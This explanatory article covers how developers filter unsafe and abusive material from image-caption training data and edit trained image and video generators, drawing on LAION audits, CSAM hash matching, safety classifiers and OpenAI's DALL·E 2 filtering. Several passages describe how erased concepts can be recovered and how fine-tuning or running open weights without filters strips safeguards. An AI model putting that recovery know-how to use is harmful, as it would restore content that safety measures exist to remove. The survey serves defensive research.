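# Keeping unsafe and culturally inappropriate content out of multimodal generative models: filtering training data and editing trained models

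## How these models learn from web data, and two ways to remove content

A multimodal generative model is an AI model that handles more than one kind of data, such as text and images, and produces new text, images or video. Examples include image generators like Stable Diffusion, video generators, and chatbots that can describe a photograph. Developers train most of these models on more material from the public web than any team could review by hand. That material includes pornography, violence, hateful imagery, records of abuse and cultural stereotypes, and a model that learns from it can produce similar content.

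Developers can remove such content before or after training. Data filtering removes samples from the training data. Model editing changes a trained model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so that the model stops producing certain content. Researchers call this concept erasure when an edit targets a single concept in an image or video generator, such as nudity or one artist's style.

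### Image-caption pairs

An image generator learns from pictures paired with text. One low-cost source of such pairs is alt-text, the short description a web page's author can attach to an image for screen readers and search engines. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022, *LAION-5B*) assembled a widely used open collection this way. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive whose roughly monthly snapshots each cover about 3 billion web pages, and looked for images with alt-text. After downloading the images, they discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data.

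Schuhmann and colleagues then made the main cut using CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers, which are similar when the picture and the sentence belong together. They dropped every English pair whose similarity fell below 0.28 and every other pair below 0.26, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left just under 6 billion. The score measures only whether the words fit the picture, so an explicit photograph with an accurate description can pass easily, and removing unsafe material takes a separate step. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists unsafe content among the usual faults of raw web pairs, along with mismatched text, spam and duplicates.

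Alt-text is often short, vague or wrong, and some developers now replace it with captions from another AI model. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to caption about 800 million images at an average of 109 words each. In a smaller test on 130 million images, the team trained three otherwise identical models on brief captions, detailed captions and an even mix of both. The detailed captions gave the best results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and place. Captions matter for content removal because a model can learn from a picture what a wound looks like, and the caption determines which words will later make it generate one.

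### The parts of an image generator

The usual design is the diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the version behind Stable Diffusion. It has three parts:

- The autoencoder is a compressor. Its encoder shrinks an image to a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into a full image. Generation happens on the small grid, which saves a great deal of computation.
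- The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer the image generator, roughly one list for each word or piece of a word.
- The denoising network does the drawing.

To train the denoising network, developers add random noise to the latent of a training image and have the network predict that noise from the noisy latent and the caption. The quantity that training tries to make small is

average of ‖n − ε(zₜ, c)‖²

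where n is the noise that the developers added, zₜ is the latent at noise level t, c is the encoded caption and ε(zₜ, c) is the network's prediction. (The network also receives t.) To make a new picture, the software fills a latent with pure noise, asks the network for its prediction, removes part of the predicted noise and repeats. Lens does this 20 times by default. The decoder then produces the image.

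The network takes in the prompt through a mechanism called cross-attention. At each position in the grid, it draws more information from the pieces of the prompt that are more relevant to that position. For "a red ball on grass", the positions where the ball is forming would draw most from "red" and "ball".

The parts of a model can be trained together or separately. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the denoising network. The Lens team took its autoencoder from FLUX.2, another image generator, and used GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI, as its text encoder. It froze both and trained only the denoising network. Filtering the training images for a model built this way does not change the text encoder, so an encoder that learned from unfiltered text may still represent a violent or sexual prompt in detail, even if the denoising network has never seen matching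 pictures.

### How a prompt steers denoising

Developers strengthen the pull of the prompt with a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blank out a share of the captions, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without text. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, an early text-to-image system from OpenAI, blanked 20% of them in a final round of training. *Moving Alphabet* (2026), a study of video generation, used 10% throughout. At each step of generation the network then makes two predictions, and the software combines them:

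ε̂ = ε(zₜ, ∅) + s · (ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, ∅))

Here ε(zₜ, ∅) is the unconditional prediction, the noise the network would remove if the caption were empty. Following it alone leads to a plausible image that could be of anything. The conditional prediction, ε(zₜ, c), takes the prompt into account. The difference between the two is the prompt's contribution, which the weight s scales. According to *Generative Models* (2026), the model ignores the prompt at s = 0, follows the ordinary conditional prediction at s = 1, and above 1 also moves away from the unconditional prediction.

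Suppose that for one number in the grid the network predicts 0.2 without the caption and 0.3 with it. At s = 5, the default in Lens, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.7. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one, where w is s − 1. They found that a higher weight makes individual images look better but reduces variety.

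The formula also helps explain what an edit can and cannot do. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that interfere with guidance, so that the model steers away from a concept, from methods that make the concept unlikely under any guidance. An edit that only redirects guidance may leave intact what the model learned about the concept, and a different input may still make the model generate it.

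### Video generators and models that write text

Video generators work in much the same way. *FrameForge* (2026) builds on HunyuanVideo 1.5, whose autoencoder compresses video by a factor of 4 in time and 16 in space. Its denoising network predicts a velocity, which describes the path between noise and clean video, whereas older designs predict the noise itself. Lens uses the same family of training methods for still images.

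Models that read images and write text work differently from diffusion models. *Data Processing Techniques for Modern Multimodal Models* (Li, Ding and Chen, 2024) describes how developers take an existing language model and feed it the image as tokens, the units in which it already handles text. The model then produces ordinary text, without denoising. The paper lists a filter for "not safe for work" (NSFW) material for all five diffusion models in its comparison, and for none of the five image-reading models. Li and colleagues attribute this to the smaller, curated image-text sets that image-reading models often use, and to the large-scale text training that the language model inside has already had. Filtering the image-caption pairs does not remove what the language model learned from that earlier text.

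### Filtering, editing and blocks outside the model

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts safeguards by the stage at which they act: training data curation, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring after deployment. Data filtering belongs to the first stage. The Lens team cleaned its data in nine steps, and the NSFW filter was the third, after the removal of broken and undersized files and before a filter for aesthetic quality. Developers have to choose the filter before training, which for Lens took about 192,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips. A developer who later wants a stricter filter must train again to get its full effect. Model editing is appealing largely because it starts from the finished weights and avoids this retraining.

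Prompt blocks and output checks do not change a model's weights. A prompt block refuses requests that look harmful, and an output check withholds finished pictures that look harmful. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe these two as the typical safety filters for image generators. They work as long as the developer controls the computer running the model, but someone who has the weights can run the model without these filters. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) therefore regard measures taken during training as more durable for openly released models.

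### Access, fine-tuning and LoRA

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send prompts through a website or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report, points out that nobody can recall such a model after release. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, though *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of text models, argues that closed models could benefit too.

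Open weights also permit fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Most fine-tuning is harmless, such as when a studio teaches a generator its house style or a shop teaches it a product, but the same procedure can restore what a developer removed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore requires any safeguard applied after the main training run to survive adversarial fine-tuning, which is fine-tuning intended to remove the safeguard. It adds that if a model learns well from its prompt, a user may be able to supply the missing knowledge there, without any training.

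Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes it much cheaper by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. If a layer of the network multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, LoRA changes the layer's output to

y = Wx + BAx

where A and B are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. For a W of 1,000 by 1,000, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers. With A and B only four numbers thin, LoRA adjusts 8,000. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) puts the saving at a factor of 10,000 in trainable weights and a factor of 3 in memory. B usually starts at zero, so the add-on changes nothing until training begins. Afterwards, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, the user can add BA into W for good, and the altered model runs at the same cost as the original. The add-on can also travel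 as a small separate file. A developer who ships a safety edit only in that form has shipped something the user can leave off.

### Measuring safety and quality

The basic safety measure is the unsafe rate, the share of a model's outputs that a safety classifier labels unsafe on a given set of prompts. A safety classifier is a model that labels an image or text as safe or unsafe under a stated policy. The rate can change a lot depending on the prompts and the classifier. Friedrich and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts chosen to draw out unsafe images. One model had an unsafe rate of 1.2% on the ordinary prompts and 18.3% on the adversarial ones. Its overall rate was 16.6%, but would have been different with another mix of the two.

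The same researchers ran four classifiers over the 7.94 million images in their training pool, and over the 10,000 outputs of that one model.

| Safety classifier | Training images flagged | Outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.2% | 16.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| Stable Diffusion Safety Checker | 2.4% | 9.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 12.8% | 9.2% |

LlamaGuard flagged about ten times as many training images as LlavaGuard did, but only slightly more than half as many outputs. No fixed correction converts one classifier's results into another's, so unsafe rates are hard to compare between studies that used different classifiers. Comparisons made with a single classifier are more reliable. When Friedrich and colleagues compared large-scale models whose training data contained no, some or more unsafe material, all four classifiers ranked the models in the same order.

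"Unsafe" in these tests means content covered by the classifier's policy, whether or not it is illegal. Friedrich and colleagues did not test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent. They note that they could not lawfully have trained or evaluated on such content. No single policy suits every audience, and Schuhmann and colleagues warned that their own classifiers were imperfect, particularly given how much opinions differ between cultures.

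Friedrich and colleagues had removed every image that LlavaGuard flagged from that model's training data, so LlavaGuard's 16.6% is a residual unsafe rate, the rate that remains after this filtering. A possible source is composition, a model's ability to combine concepts that it saw only separately in training. Nichol and colleagues show a harmless example, a corgi wearing a bow tie and a birthday hat.

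Removal can also damage the model, and researchers usually check for this with two scores. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) runs generated and real images through an image-recognition network and compares the average and spread of the resulting features. A lower FID is better. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well each image matches its prompt, and higher is better. Both scores are too coarse to reliably detect the loss of a specific ability. Friedrich and colleagues computed them on 30,000 images made from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so a model could lose the ability to draw a medical illustration without much effect on either score. FID can also understate a loss of variety. When the same researchers cut the training set to 100,000 images, a distance based on another network's features roughly doubled on their safety prompts, while FID on the same outputs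 rose only from about 40 to 44.

Researchers also test concept erasure directly by prompting the edited model with the concept's name and using an image classifier to look for the concept in the results. A low score shows that the plain prompt no longer produces the concept, but not whether the concept is gone or, in Lu and colleagues' terms, the model merely avoids it.

Evidence on filtering and editing therefore has to show whether removal lowers unsafe output and whether it withstands attempts to undo it. Testing the first requires comparing models that differ only in the filter or the edit, using the same prompts and the same classifier. Getting a model to produce content that filtering or editing should have removed is called recovery. How serious a recovery is depends on the access and resources it requires and how often it succeeds.

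## What audits found in the training collections

Researchers audit a training collection by searching it, scoring a sample of it with a classifier, or comparing it with lists of known illegal images. An audit can establish that a kind of material is present and roughly how common it is. Outsiders can audit only the collections they can obtain, so most of the evidence concerns two public ones from LAION, a non-profit based in Germany. LAION-400M, from 2021, lists about 414 million image-text pairs. LAION-5B, which Schuhmann and colleagues assembled in 2022, lists 5.85 billion. Both contain captions and links rather than the images themselves, which anyone training on them must download from the original websites.

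### Pornography and stereotypes in LAION-400M

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe typed ordinary words into LAION-400M's public search page within weeks of the dataset's release (*Multimodal datasets*, 2021). Words such as "Asian", "Indian", "big" and "mummy" returned images from pornographic websites, and some results showed rape. However, the page used CLIP to find images, so the results could partly reflect CLIP's own associations.

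To check, the researchers downloaded all the collection's captions and links and selected the pairs whose captions contained one of three words. They then counted how many of these also had a term from a short list, including "porn", "sex" and "hot", in the caption or web address. The last column of the table shows how many of those LAION itself had labeled NSFW.

| Word in caption | Pairs | Also had a listed term | Labelled NSFW by LAION |
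|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 |

LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the images in the whole collection were NSFW. The percentages in the table don't estimate that share, because the researchers chose words that had already produced bad results. The count is also crude, because a text search for "hot" also matches "photo" and "hotel" unless it is limited to whole words. Still, false matches alone can't easily explain the gap between the last two columns. A developer who relied on LAION's label would have kept most of these pairs.

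The same audit showed that the CLIP cut could favour offensive captions. LAION-400M kept only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.3. For a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins, CLIP gave 0.28 to a caption describing an astronaut with the American flag and 0.31 to one describing a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit. Only the second would have passed the cut. Birhane and colleagues wrote both captions, so the example shows that this can happen, but not how often.

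### Hateful captions as the collection grew

Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They took 100,000 captions from each of the files that make up the two collections, which gave 3.2 million captions from the smaller one and 12.8 million from the larger. A text classifier called pysentimiento gave each caption three probabilities: that it was hateful, that it targeted a particular group, and that it was aggressive. Their main measure was

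hate content rate = 100 × (captions with any of the three above 0.5) / (captions sampled)

The rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, a difference of about 46 captions per 100,000. The paper reports a relative increase of nearly 12%. This figure is cautious because it compares the top of the 95% confidence interval for the smaller collection (0.304%) with the bottom of the interval for the larger one (0.341%).

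The difference matters more at full size. Extrapolating from LAION-400M gives an estimate of at most 7.1 million such captions in LAION-2B-en, but the sample from LAION-2B-en itself gives an estimate of at least 7.9 million. Auditing one version of a collection is therefore a poor substitute for auditing the next.

Growth itself may not have caused the increase. LAION had lowered the CLIP cutoff from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger collection, and Birhane and colleagues suggest that LAION may also have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl. The results also depend on how the classifier scores hate. It gave a 0.90 probability of being hateful to a political headline about government spending on illegal immigrants, which some readers would call hateful and others merely partisan. The researchers knew of no work on how well the classifier handles different varieties of English.

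They also tested whether filtering images removes hateful captions. LAION provides an unsafe score for each image and recommends a cutoff of 0.5. Among images at or above the cutoff, 6.25% had captions that were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of those below it. Removing the flagged images would therefore remove some hateful text, but it would leave captions about sexual violence against women that accompany inoffensive pictures, because an image-only filter cannot detect them.

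### Child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B

The most consequential audit was the Stanford Internet Observatory's search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). The researchers could not lawfully view such images, so they relied mainly on hashes, digital fingerprints that let a computer match an image against a list of known abuse material.

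Thiel described the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*). The team sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its fingerprint with those of known material. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are permitted to look at such images and could rule out false matches. It then looked for similar images elsewhere in the collection and checked those too. For images that PhotoDNA did not recognise, the team used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn and sent the highest-scoring links to the Canadian centre. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) also supplied a list of exact fingerprints, which the team compared with those already stored in the collection.

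MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that, in one segment of the data, an initial 27 matches led to 2,773 similar images, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of them, but these were only 43 different pictures, some repeated up to eight times. Repetition is a concern because a model is more likely to reproduce an image that appears many times in its training data.

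The team found 3,226 suspected items in the collection, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). That is about one confirmed item in every 5.8 million pairs. The true number is certainly higher, because lists of known material are incomplete and about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead. The images behind those links may have been online when developers downloaded them for training. Thiel told Hendrix the real total might be two to five times what the team had found, but called this a gut feeling.

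LAION withdrew both LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. There had been earlier warnings. In August 2022, someone reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. 404 Media found that a LAION-5B engineer took seven months to reply that the link was dead and the entry was gone. LAION had filtered for illegal content from the start, using keywords and CLIP. Thiel thinks LAION could have removed every known illegal item while building the collection if it had worked with a child-safety organisation.

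### The cleaned collection, Re-LAION-5B

On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a revised collection of about 5.5 billion pairs. It had obtained 16.2 million hashes of known images and links from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and further hashes from Thiel. LAION compared these with fingerprints it had computed in early 2023, which let it find matches without opening any links. It removed 2,236 entries, including the 1,008 that Stanford had identified. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children.

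LAION treats 2,236 as an upper bound on the links to suspected CSAM in the original collection, and argues that it refutes estimates of many thousands. The number bounds only material that LAION's partners already knew about, and it depends almost entirely on exact fingerprints, which no longer match once an image has been resized or otherwise altered. LAION has a point that the number could also be too high, since many of the links were probably dead by then. But the count cannot rule out Thiel's higher guess, which includes material that is not on any list of known material.

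Comparing a corrected list with the original could expose the removed links, so LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries. One edition omits about 65 million of the original pairs, selected by a combination of image scores and suspicious keywords. A stricter edition omits about 176 million, or 3%, to exclude most pornography as well. Anyone who still has a copy of LAION-5B can delete whatever is missing from the new version.

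### Models already trained on the old collection

LAION-5B is a list of links to images, which developers download to train their models. Deleting an entry from the list affects only later downloads. Developers who have already saved the image still have it, and models already trained on it do not change. To undo the image's effect on a trained model, a developer has to train again on cleaned data or edit the model.

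This is why Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in the models rather than the datasets. The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a broad cross-section of LAION-5B, including pornography, and Thiel estimated that thousands of other models derived from version 1.5. Stability AI, which funded LAION-5B, told 404 Media that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset and that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5. The Stanford report recommended ending distribution of models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Runway later removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but this did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

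An audit cannot show how much the abuse images themselves changed what these models can generate. According to the Stanford report, a model can combine what it has learned about sexual activity with what it has learned about children, so its ability to produce such images need not come from the CSAM in its training data. The report still describes some influence as likely, particularly where images of the same victim recur. Measuring that influence would take controlled training runs like those that Friedrich and colleagues carried out with other kinds of unsafe material.

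### Smaller and newer collections

Audits of smaller collections can cover every item. Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, checked all 558,000 pairs used in the first training stage of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. LlavaGuard flagged 7,600 images. A language model, Command R+, then reviewed LlavaGuard's explanations and narrowed the flagged images to 7,111. A separate text classifier flagged 892 captions. After accounting for overlap, the researchers removed 7,531 pairs, 1.3% of the collection. In 420 of these pairs, the caption was flagged but the image had passed, which supports the earlier advice to check both. The researchers did not have people verify the flags, and they did not train a model on the cleaned set, so the study does not show how many removals were mistakes or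 whether LLaVA would have behaved differently.

Data used to build safety tools can also contain abuse imagery. Researchers use NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images, to build nudity detectors. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, reports nearly 680 images in the collection that the centre knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. That rate, almost one in a thousand, is far higher than in LAION-5B, though the centre also used manual review and NudeNet draws partly on pornographic websites. NudeNet had been available since June 2019, and the centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it.

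Some newer collections build on the results of earlier audits. *MONET* (2026), an open collection for image generators, kept only the LAION-2B-en pairs that also appear in the stricter edition of Re-LAION, which removed 1.29 million images. It then dropped another 1.19 million that at least one of three NSFW classifiers had flagged, leaving 118.6 million. A final check of the 100 closest matches to each of a small set of NSFW images found nothing harmful. This result is reassuring about common kinds of pornography but is weak evidence about rare material. At the rate confirmed in LAION-5B, a collection of this size would contain about 20 abuse images, which a check by hand could easily miss.

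Audits also find only the kinds of content they check for. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) reports pregnancy ultrasounds in a collection of 400 million images. An NSFW classifier would rate these as harmless, but they are medical images that people may have shared only to announce a pregnancy to friends. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels the people across that entire collection, so researchers can compare biases in the data with biases in the models trained on it. Work on video has focused more on trained models than on their training data. For example, *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied which video generators people use to make sexual content.

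### Commercial training data

Outsiders know much less about the data behind commercial models because they cannot inspect it. Thiel suspected that other generators had the same problem to varying degrees. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it does not use LAION, according to Fortune (2023). Google trained its first Imagen model partly on LAION-400M and decided not to release it in 2022, after its own audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

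Amazon has since provided a rare set of figures, which also shows how misleading raw detections can be. NCMEC, which collects reports of suspected CSAM from US companies, received 1.1 million from Amazon's AI division in 2025. NCMEC noted in *The Work Never Stops* (2026) that these reports contained no information it could act on. In an interview carried by The Star (*Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, 2026), an NCMEC executive said the volume raised many questions about where the data came from.

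In April 2026, Amazon (2026) answered some of them in a letter to US Senator Chuck Grassley. Its automated scans of public web data had produced 1,098,047 detections. Human reviewers confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and found that the other 99.6% were false alarms. Amazon withdrew the mistaken reports and said it had removed all the detected items before training. According to a separate count by NCMEC, other sources made more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in AI training data that year. The letter does not give the number of images Amazon scanned, so the rate of confirmed CSAM cannot be calculated and compared with LAION's. It also gives no figures for pornography, violence or hate.

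## How filters pick out unsafe material, and what else they discard

Amazon's scans mistakenly flagged about 250 pictures for every abuse image that its reviewers confirmed. All filters flag some safe material by mistake and miss some unsafe material. How often each error happens depends partly on what the filter compares an image with: a list of known images, a list of words, a set of labelled examples or a written policy.

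### Hash matching

Hash matching, used in the Stanford audit and the Re-LAION clean-up, is a way to search for known illegal images by their digital fingerprints. Exact hashes fail once someone alters a picture, so PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ use perceptual hashes, which give similar pictures similar fingerprints. The software reports a match when two fingerprints differ by less than a set amount. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends PDQ for images and YouTube's CSAI Match for video. It also refers developers to NCMEC's lists, which cover known CSAM, other exploitative content and AI-generated CSAM.

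People have already verified the images on such a list, so a match is strong evidence. But no comparable list covers all the violent or pornographic pictures on the web, and even for abuse images, hash matching misses new ones. Thorn (2025) therefore offers developers both hash matching and a classifier for new abuse images.

### Keyword rules

A keyword rule removes an image-caption pair if the caption contains a word from a list. Li and colleagues give the public list LDNOOBW as an example. The rule takes very little computation because it does not use the image, but it depends entirely on what the website's author wrote. A survey of the million most popular websites found that 10.9% of home-page images with alt-text had uninformative text, such as "blank". A keyword rule would keep any of these images, whatever they showed.

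Keyword rules can also remove harmless material about particular groups. In LAION-400M, a rule against the word "Latina" would have removed 10,658 image-text pairs that contained a sexual term Birhane and colleagues searched for, but also 27,111 pairs that contained none of those terms. Earlier research found that the word list used to filter C4, a large text collection, was more likely to remove text that mentioned marginalised identities.

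### Classifiers on image embeddings

Many filters work on an embedding, the list of numbers into which a model such as CLIP turns a picture. Developers can compare the image's embedding with the embeddings of unsafe phrases and flag the image if they are close. They can also train a small classifier on embeddings of images that people have labelled safe or unsafe. In its simplest form, the classifier computes

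s = σ(w · e + b)

where e is the embedding, w and b are numbers learned from the labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The filter removes the image if s is at or above a threshold t. LAION used two classifiers based on CLIP embeddings, one for inappropriate images in general and one for sexual content.

Embeddings are convenient for sensitive material because a filter can classify them without keeping the original images. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a service that computes an image's embedding, permanently deletes the image and classifies only the embedding. But a classifier of this kind can inherit faults from the model that made the embedding. Earlier tests of CLIP, for example, found that it misclassified pictures of Black people as non-human more often than pictures of other groups.

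### Models that apply a written policy

LlavaGuard is a vision-language model that takes an image and a written safety policy as input and returns text giving a rating of safe or unsafe, the relevant policy category and a short explanation. A developer who wants to keep surgical photographs but remove other images of wounds can rewrite the policy. An embedding classifier would usually need new labelled examples for the same change.

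OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that applies written policies to text. It reports that, despite this flexibility, the model can need a lot of time and computing power, and classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. Computing demands matter even more when a collection has billions of images, so a developer may run a faster, less demanding classifier on everything and use a policy model only for the images it flags.

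### Why most of what a filter removes can be safe

Suppose 1% of a collection of a billion images, or 10 million, are unsafe, and a filter catches 95% of the unsafe images but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The filter removes 9.5 million unsafe images and leaves 500,000. It also discards 49.5 million of the 990 million safe images, so about 16% of the images it removes are unsafe.

The general formula for that share, called precision, is

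precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of the collection that is unsafe, r is the share of unsafe images the filter catches (its recall) and f is the share of safe images it wrongly flags. When p is small, the safe images so outnumber the unsafe ones that even a low f produces more mistakes than correct removals.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In the table, the classifier's underlying scores for safe and unsafe images are assumed to follow separate bell curves of the same width, placed so that the middle row matches the example.

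| Threshold | Unsafe images caught | Safe images wrongly flagged | Unsafe images left | Safe images discarded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 16.8% | 100,000 | 166 million | 6% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 500,000 | 49.5 million | 16% |
| High | 80% | 0.7% | 2 million | 7 million | 53% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low removes another 400,000 unsafe images but also discards more than 116 million safe ones, or about 290 for each unsafe image. In 2026, Friedrich and colleagues measured whether losing so many safe images makes a model worse.

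The problem is far worse for very rare material. At the rate confirmed in LAION-5B, a billion images would include about 170 abuse images. The same filter would catch around 160 of them and wrongly flag 50 million other images. Finding such material requires hash matching or a classifier that wrongly flags far fewer images, usually followed by human review.

### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

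On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes a model's training, performance and weaknesses, for a new classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) calls the card the first of its kind in a field where platforms had relied on a few opaque classifiers. OpenAI's work with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) made it possible to train and test the classifier on restricted data from past cases.

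OpenAI estimated that, on images uploaded by users, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be right. In outside tests, reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video generators, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, and SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

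Neither result shows how well the classifier would clean a training collection. The 72% applies only to high-confidence flags, and precision also depends on how common abuse images are in the material a company checks. If they are rarer in a random sample of the web than among fal's images, precision would be lower on the web sample.

The card also reports that the main detection signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images of Black children, 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups. If the test images are representative, a training collection cleaned with this classifier would retain a larger share of the abuse images of Black children than of other children.

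Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, and that OpenAI depends on datasets from other organisations. Among its limitations, the card itself lists the lack of common standards in the field and the difficulty of working with such sensitive data. Other developers do not publish comparable cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether their classifiers do better. *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, an earlier Tech Policy Press article, argued that teams without such figures set the wrong thresholds and send the wrong images to human reviewers.

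A developer could remove every image of a child instead of trying to recognise abuse, but would then depend on tools that detect children, which also make errors.

### How OpenAI filtered the data for DALL·E 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) is the fullest early account of filtering by a commercial developer. DALL·E 2 was an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. To remove graphic violence and sexual content from that data, OpenAI began with a written specification and only a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category.

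OpenAI then improved the classifiers through active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which images people label next. To reduce false alarms, it set the threshold so low that the classifier flagged nearly every unsafe image and many safe ones. People then labelled the flagged images. Because most were harmless, the labels provided examples of the classifier's mistakes for further training, and the labellers saw less disturbing material.

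To find unsafe images that the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, each on a different part of the labelled data, and tested each version on the rest. The tests showed which kinds of unsafe image the classifier tended to pass. OpenAI then searched the unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label them.

For the final run, OpenAI chose a threshold that favoured catching unsafe images over keeping safe ones, reasoning that developers can always teach a model more with new data later, but find it much harder to remove what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate the content policy. This is close to the middle row of the table above, where the filter removes 5.9% of the collection, mostly by mistake.

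To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, its earlier image generator, that differed only in whether their training data was filtered. When prompted for explicit or graphic content, the version trained on filtered data generally produced less of it. This is evidence that filtering reduces such content, but OpenAI did not report how often either version produced unsafe images, so the size of the reduction is unclear.

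The comparison also revealed a side effect. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the filter had removed more images of women than of men, because the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, because the classifiers were biased, or both. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* later mentioned both possibilities.

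Word counts from the captions supported the suspicion. The filters used only the images, but every image had a caption, so OpenAI could compare word frequencies before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14%, and that of "man" by 6%.

#### Reweighting the remaining images

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats from a dataset that is half cats and half dogs, which leaves two cats for every dog. Doubling the training loss for each dog image has the same effect as showing it twice, and restores the balance.

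With real data, nobody has to decide in advance which groups need more weight. OpenAI drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each had come from. The weight of an image x was then

weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that an image came from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the cats and dogs example, a dog picture would have a probability of 0.6 and a weight of 1.5. A cat picture would have a probability of about 0.43 and a weight of 0.75, so the dog picture again counts twice as much.

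OpenAI deliberately made this classifier weak by putting a simple layer on top of a small CLIP model. The classifier was meant to detect broad categories that the filter had made less common, and a stronger one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead.

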